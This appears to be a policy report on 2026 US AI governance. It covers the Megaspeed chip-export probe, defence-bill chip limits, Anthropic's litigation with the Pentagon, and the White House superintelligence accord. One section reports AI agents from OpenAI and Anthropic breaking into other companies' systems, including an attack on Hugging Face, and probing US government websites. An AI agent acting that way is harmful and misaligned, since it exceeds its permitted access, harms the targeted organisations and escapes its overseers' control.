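Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out computing power to customers including Alibaba. Trade records cited by the *New York Times* indicate that a Malaysian subsidiary spent more than $4.8 billion on AI processors and servers between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?*. American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping move restricted chips into China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and by mid-November 2026 no authority had established that it had broken American export rules.

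Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a joint government statement reported by AFP in Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). The *New York Times* reported that the Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says Commerce had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

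In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask about the Megaspeed investigation. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that BIS staff then had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. They also said that staff could not mention Megaspeed in external communications. The sources did not know whether Teter had asked for anything specific, so the sequence does not prove that he caused the restrictions. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

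The matter became a political crisis in November 2026, when Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so.

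The main effect on policy was to expose a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, and the BIS press release credited it to them. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules in this way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took the wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

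Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule, which BIS had never enforced.

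In effect, the administration restored part of the Biden rule it had dropped 18 months earlier. Both rules were meant to keep China from getting computing power through third countries, but Biden's also capped what most other countries could buy for themselves.

A court may strike down the new rule. BIS had advised companies that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. A data-centre company could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the power. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these services, which would expose companies to penalties for business they had thought was legal.

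### The 2027 defence bill

Hawks in Congress spent 2026 trying to put chip limits into law. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one performance level and bar them from selling chips above a higher level to China. Under the version he introduced, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution.

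Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a social media post claiming that it would tie Trump's hands and that "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic officials were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s, but that he himself would advise against it. Mast's committee approved the bill 42–2 on 21 January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

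Two other bills address ways around a ban on sales. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips be trackable after export, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China and, if negotiations failed, extend American controls to the allies' companies. The bill matters most to ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own, so companies could still service them with American permission.

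The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill contained all three measures, but the version the House passed in July had no comparable limits. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove the AI OVERWATCH provisions and change the Chip Security Act. After the midterms, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both said they wanted chip restrictions in the final bill. The White House had contributed language on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

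Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, Eastland reports. All three measures were then due to go into the final bill with few changes. Congressional leaders had not published that text by 4 December, and accounts differ on how long it would ban sales of the most advanced chips. Eastland writes that the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in a revised draft. An 18-month ban passed in December 2026 could end in mid-2028, while Trump is still president.

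The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, and anything more powerful. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells, so the bill would write his stated policy into law. It would apparently still let Commerce license H200s, whose sale had alarmed the hawks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, proposed a ban that included H200s, but the committee had not taken up his proposal when it approved Mast's bill.

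The defence bill still has to pass both chambers and get Trump's signature. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July over military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. In early December, leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill so that both would pass.

### How each side used its influence

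Huang's access to Trump brought Nvidia the quickest results. It preceded the H20 reversal and the H200 decision, and White House support helped the company defeat the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia could easily lose these gains, because they depend on Trump's continued support and on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips. The access also became a liability after Huang resigned. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of office and Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate why Trump intervened.

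Hearings can't change an export licence, but they have made Nvidia answer questions in public. At the Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track the location of its chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement made it much harder to argue that the Chip Security Act requires something impossible. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

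Mast's release of the licensing records gave critics figures and company names that Commerce had kept confidential. The effect of the release alone is hard to measure, because Jeffries had already called for chip limits in the defence bill ten days earlier and Nvidia was stopping its H200 shipments at about the same time. The release may matter more for future licences, since officials now know a committee chair can reveal whom they approved.

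Of these tactics, only attaching the bills to the defence bill could directly change the law. It failed in 2025 but had nearly succeeded by early December 2026. The scandal probably helped by weakening Nvidia during the private negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped a year earlier. But the Senate's draft already included AI OVERWATCH in July, before the story broke. AI OVERWATCH was also harder to remove because the Democrats had won the election and because it overlapped with Trump's own policy on Blackwells.

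### Why majorities in Congress have seldom bound the president

The president can allow chip sales to China without a new law, but legislators who want to block them need enough votes to override his veto. The 42–2 committee vote for Mast's bill suggests that a veto-proof majority might exist, but the committee's Republicans took little political risk in supporting it. Mast had presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits, and they did not yet have to vote on overriding a veto.

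Because the negotiations over the 2025 defence bill were private, the White House and Nvidia had to persuade only a few leaders, and most members never had to choose publicly between Banks and Trump. Secrecy about licences also helped the administration, because until November 2026 legislators debated sales to China without knowing which companies BIS had approved.

AI OVERWATCH would fix only part of this. Congress would get advance notice of sales, but the president could veto a joint resolution blocking one. Arms sales work the same way, and Congress has never stopped one with such a resolution. In 2019, Trump vetoed three that would have blocked sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The flat ban on the most powerful chips would constrain a president more, because he could not allow those sales unless Congress changed the law. For H200s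 and other chips below that level, Congress would probably still need a veto-proof majority each time it wanted to stop a licence.

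## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and defence contractors after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Congress had not passed a law on the terms an AI supplier may set for military users, so the two sides fought first over a contract and then in court. The administration and the court papers call the Defense Department the Department of War.

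### The refused uses and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

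On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every supplier by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

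The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The designation normally lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

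Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal, but the talks failed.

### The case for each side

Anthropic argued that it knew its models' weaknesses better than its customers did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can lawfully buy some commercial data about Americans, but they have never had enough staff to combine it into a profile of everyone. If AI did that work, a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. Anthropic also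 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the Pentagon found the terms unacceptable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The government's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Voters can remove a president and courts can stop him from breaking the law, but neither chooses a supplier's terms of use. Terms such as "mass surveillance" also need interpretation, and a commander may have no time to discuss them with a company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First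 Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but they are much weaker grounds for calling Anthropic a security risk. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. Officials then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a later version, although the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile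 with a fear of sabotage. His defenders could answer that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but that wouldn't explain banning contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written in his own assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press. Lin blocked the designation under that law, Trump's order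 to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law at issue, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intentions. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found it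 enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations.

The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had allegedly claimed that a military operation would violate its terms. Lin had found neither persuasive. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

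The difference between the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about what counts as a risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the designation before it followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing government work, which supports the majority's conclusion. But a customer who disagrees with a supplier about a contract would normally go elsewhere. The contractor ban and Michael's complaints about the press are easier to explain if the government meant to punish Anthropic.

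On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts and tell contractors to remove it from their work on those contracts.

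According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's record. After the talks collapsed, the military had also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

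### Who took which side

Some of Anthropic's opponents on AI regulation supported the company in court. The trade associations TechNet and CCIA, which had fought state AI bills, joined a brief on its side. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also filed in support of Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Before the September ruling, the docket listed only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer.

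The trade associations had a commercial reason to help, because their members sell to the government. Those members told Lin's court that they feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A company could share that fear even if it disagreed with Anthropic about surveillance or weapons. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the uncertainty the ruling created for contractors.

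OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal, but some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic competes with their employers, so principle is a likelier motive than commercial interest. The dispute also worsened relations between the companies. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

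Party explains the positions of officials better than those of outside groups. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and his cabinet secretaries carried out his order. Several of the best-known former officials who supported a rehearing had served Democratic presidents, including Jake Sullivan, Susan Rice and Avril Haines, although the 17 signatories came from administrations of both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed the two judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority, but George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Steve Bannon criticised the timing of Michael's CNBC interview because Anthropic's newly listed shares were falling that day, but he was not defending the company.

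Court briefs come from organised groups with lawyers, so they are weak evidence of what voters thought or how Congress would vote. They do show that groups can oppose Anthropic's regulatory agenda and still object to the government punishing it.

### Leicht's warning about Anthropic's roles

In December 2025, two months before the ultimatum, Anton Leicht argued that one company can hardly be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political opponent at the same time. Anthropic publishes research on the dangers of AI, which governments can use only if they trust it. It also campaigns for rules to address those dangers, and it funds a group that works against the administration's allies in elections. An official who sees the company as an opponent has a reason to discount even its sound research.

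Some of what followed fits this warning. Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's limits as the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a familiar attack on safety advocates. In his reported memo, Amodei blamed the Pentagon's hostility partly on the company's support for regulation and its failure to support Trump. In November, the America First Policy Institute urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier models as a reason not to trust the company as a supplier (Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026)).

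But the government still listened to Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei and the White House discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

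Anthropic's advocacy may not have caused the dispute. The administration gave Anthropic security approvals and a large agreement in 2025, when the company's views on regulation were already well known, and Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier. A company with no political record might also have faced an ultimatum if it had refused the clause. Leicht's argument explains the severity and tone of the response better than it explains the original disagreement. It also suggests that officials may now suspect a commercial or political motive when Anthropic reports a danger.

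### Steering developers through contracts and access

In 2026 the administration used purchasing and access to influence frontier developers without asking Congress for new rules. Hegseth's January order set a condition for all AI companies that wanted Pentagon contracts. Trump's February order covered civilian agencies, and the General Services Administration removed Claude from the platform it uses to offer AI models to other agencies. The Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that is not a defence agency.

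Officials also bargained over who could use new models. The White House budget office reportedly began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos while the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. In June, the government also used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 without a new law. These decisions conflicted, since some agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model while others were removing its older ones. They look more like responses to separate problems than a settled plan for governing frontier AI.

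Lawyers and former officials expect the September ruling to have wider effects. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The 17 former officials warned that AI companies may stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Both predictions are based on a single case. A company might instead keep its safeguards and avoid military work.

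A president's power to pressure a company like Anthropic depends largely on whether he can control what military contractors do in their other business. Anthropic lost Pentagon contracts but still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, because many large companies that buy Claude also work for the military. Lin's injunction blocks that wider ban, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not revive it.

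Safety advocates could use the same method. A president who shared their aims could require independent audits or safety tests in federal AI contracts, but the next president could remove the requirement without a vote in Congress.

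## The companies' calls to slow down and the White House accord

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' computer systems. The best-known case was a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack began during an OpenAI test. By mid-September the heads of several frontier developers were calling for the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected new regulation, and at the end of the month he and six companies signed a voluntary accord.

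### From the incidents to the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI was already seeking a federal law before the attack. In early June its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited congressional leaders to promote a plan that included mandatory review of new models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The plan urged Congress to build on state measures, including the audit bill that Illinois legislators had just passed. The day before his visit, Trump had signed an order suggesting that companies give the government new models for a 30-day review before release. The incidents made the companies' requests more urgent and led some executives to talk about slowing down, which OpenAI had not emphasised in its earlier lobbying.

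On 28 July, before the executives spoke up, industry employees issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In August the White House gave a handful of companies an outline of a voluntary security framework for frontier models but did not publish the details. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

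Congress began with inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI in early September, sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and called the company's conduct "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues from both parties. One of the invited experts, Ajeya Cotra, had taken part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Both senators were critics of the industry before the incidents.

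Ted Cruz, who had spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, shifted further. By 10 September he was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The incidents contributed to his shift, but people familiar with the talks told Semafor that the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

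On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also promised that OpenAI would support state safety laws, work with other developers on industry standards, and push for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI had long wanted federal rules, so its new support for state laws and its willingness to accept slower progress were the larger changes.

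Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

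David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "go ahead" and regulate themselves. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he added, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### Why a company may want a slowdown but not slow alone

Sacks's reply raises the question of why these executives didn't slow down if they thought the pace was dangerous. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Each company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

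Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 8 and the slower company gets 2. Racing also raises the risk of an accident, which would bring lawsuits, lost customers and harsher rules for the whole industry. In this example, each company that races adds an expected loss of 2 units for A and 2 units for B. The table subtracts these losses from each company's share of the market.

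| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 6 units by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races in both cases, and so does B, and each gets 1 unit instead of the 5 it would have had if both had slowed. So the head of company A can sincerely ask for a slowdown that covers everyone and still refuse to slow down first.

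A binding rule changes the result by penalizing racing. With a penalty of 2 units, A would get 4 instead of 6 for racing if B slowed, and −1 instead of 1 if B raced, so slowing would be the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 1 unit has the same effect. An unenforced promise doesn't change the payoffs, but companies that deal with each other for years may keep such promises if they can check on one another, which embedded evaluators could help them do.

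A company may also slow down alone if it expects racing to harm it enough. Racing gains A 3 units of the market whatever B does, so A would stop if the added risk to itself outweighed that gain. This may explain why OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September, after its agents probed US government websites, as AP reported. A company whose systems have just caused trouble faces investigations and legal risks that its rivals do not fully share.

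Sacks was right about the first of Amodei's steps, which Anthropic could take without anyone's permission. His argument does not work for a coordinated slowdown, which no company can carry out alone. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit production. Some House Democrats wanted Congress to consider an antitrust waiver so that developers could work together on safety.

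Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, applied similar reasoning to countries. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". This is a serious objection to a slowdown that covers only American companies. The objection is weaker against rules on reporting incidents or hiring auditors, which cost developers some money but need not slow them much.

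### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" on 14 September, according to an AP report carried in Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A more careful version of this suspicion is that the companies have something to gain from calling for limits. A slowdown that binds everyone preserves the leader's position, and new rules make it harder for others to enter the market. Calling for regulation can also improve a company's image after its models have broken into another organization's network, because it presents one company's failure as a problem for the whole industry.

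Some of the evidence supports this reading. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders in September, while Zuckerberg, who saw less need for a slowdown, ran a company trying to catch up. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. The companies were also raising large sums. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

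But a warning that a company's main product might get out of control is an odd way to attract investors, and plaintiffs could quote it in court. Musk endorsed Amodei although xAI had less of a lead to protect. Most of the proposed duties would also fall on the companies asking for them. A bill that Schatz sponsored with Mark Warner of Virginia, for instance, placed its duties on frontier developers. It could burden a well-funded newcomer, but most small AI companies would have little to fear from it. The employees' letter came six weeks before Amodei's essay, which makes it harder to believe that executives invented the concern to promote their companies.

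These facts are consistent with the executives being worried and also standing to gain. Their motives matter less than which binding rules they would accept, and the companies differed on this. OpenAI asked in general terms for mandatory requirements, while Anthropic had already backed specific state laws that carried penalties. Zuckerberg praised the voluntary accord as "a significant positive step".

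### The accord of 29 September

Before the accord, Trump dismissed the executives' warnings. He said that the people raising them "shouldn't be bringing it up" and that "whoever wins AI wins". He denied playing down the risks but expected AI to do more good than harm. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House and then published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

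The accord is one page long. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
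- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. The document adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

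None of the four commitments concerns the pace of development, which was the subject of Amodei's essay. None requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or tell the government about an incident. The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

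The four layers resemble the checks on the accounts of American listed companies, which also have internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress strengthened those checks in 2002 and created a body to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, a developer can choose an undemanding auditor, and no one will inspect the auditor's work. But the accord commits the companies to outside evaluation now, which is one goal of safety advocates, while the audits that Illinois requires start only in 2028.

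On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his much stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that a federal law must deal with what he called the patchwork of state laws.

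Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, after voters showed their dislike of AI in the midterms, he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory. Such a rule could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

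### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counted from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, head the group, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members.

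*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists two more leaders: Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Clayton's appointment moved the White House's most visible AI job from a technology investor to an intelligence chief, which suggests that officials now saw AI more as a security problem. The appointment changed policy less than personnel, because Sacks also has a seat on the Force. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

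The Force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force has no statutory authority of its own, so a company that doesn't report an incident breaks no new law. But several of its members run agencies that can investigate companies or cancel their contracts, and the Pentagon had already shown with Anthropic how much pressure such actions could put on a company.

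In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force will take in the work of the department's existing task force against state AI laws and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It will therefore include both officials who respond to AI incidents and lawyers who challenge state attempts to prevent them.

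The signatories made their next joint commitments at a meeting with the Force on 3 December, nine weeks after the accord. They agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These details come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

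The dates make it possible to tell whether a company has kept its word, which was not possible with the September text. A company can easily announce that it has hired an auditor, but outsiders will learn little unless it also says what the auditor may examine and publishes the auditor's findings. The 31 January deadline falls just before the Force's report is due, so the Force could check the companies' work before it advises on whether the government should do more.

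### Why Congress had passed no law by December

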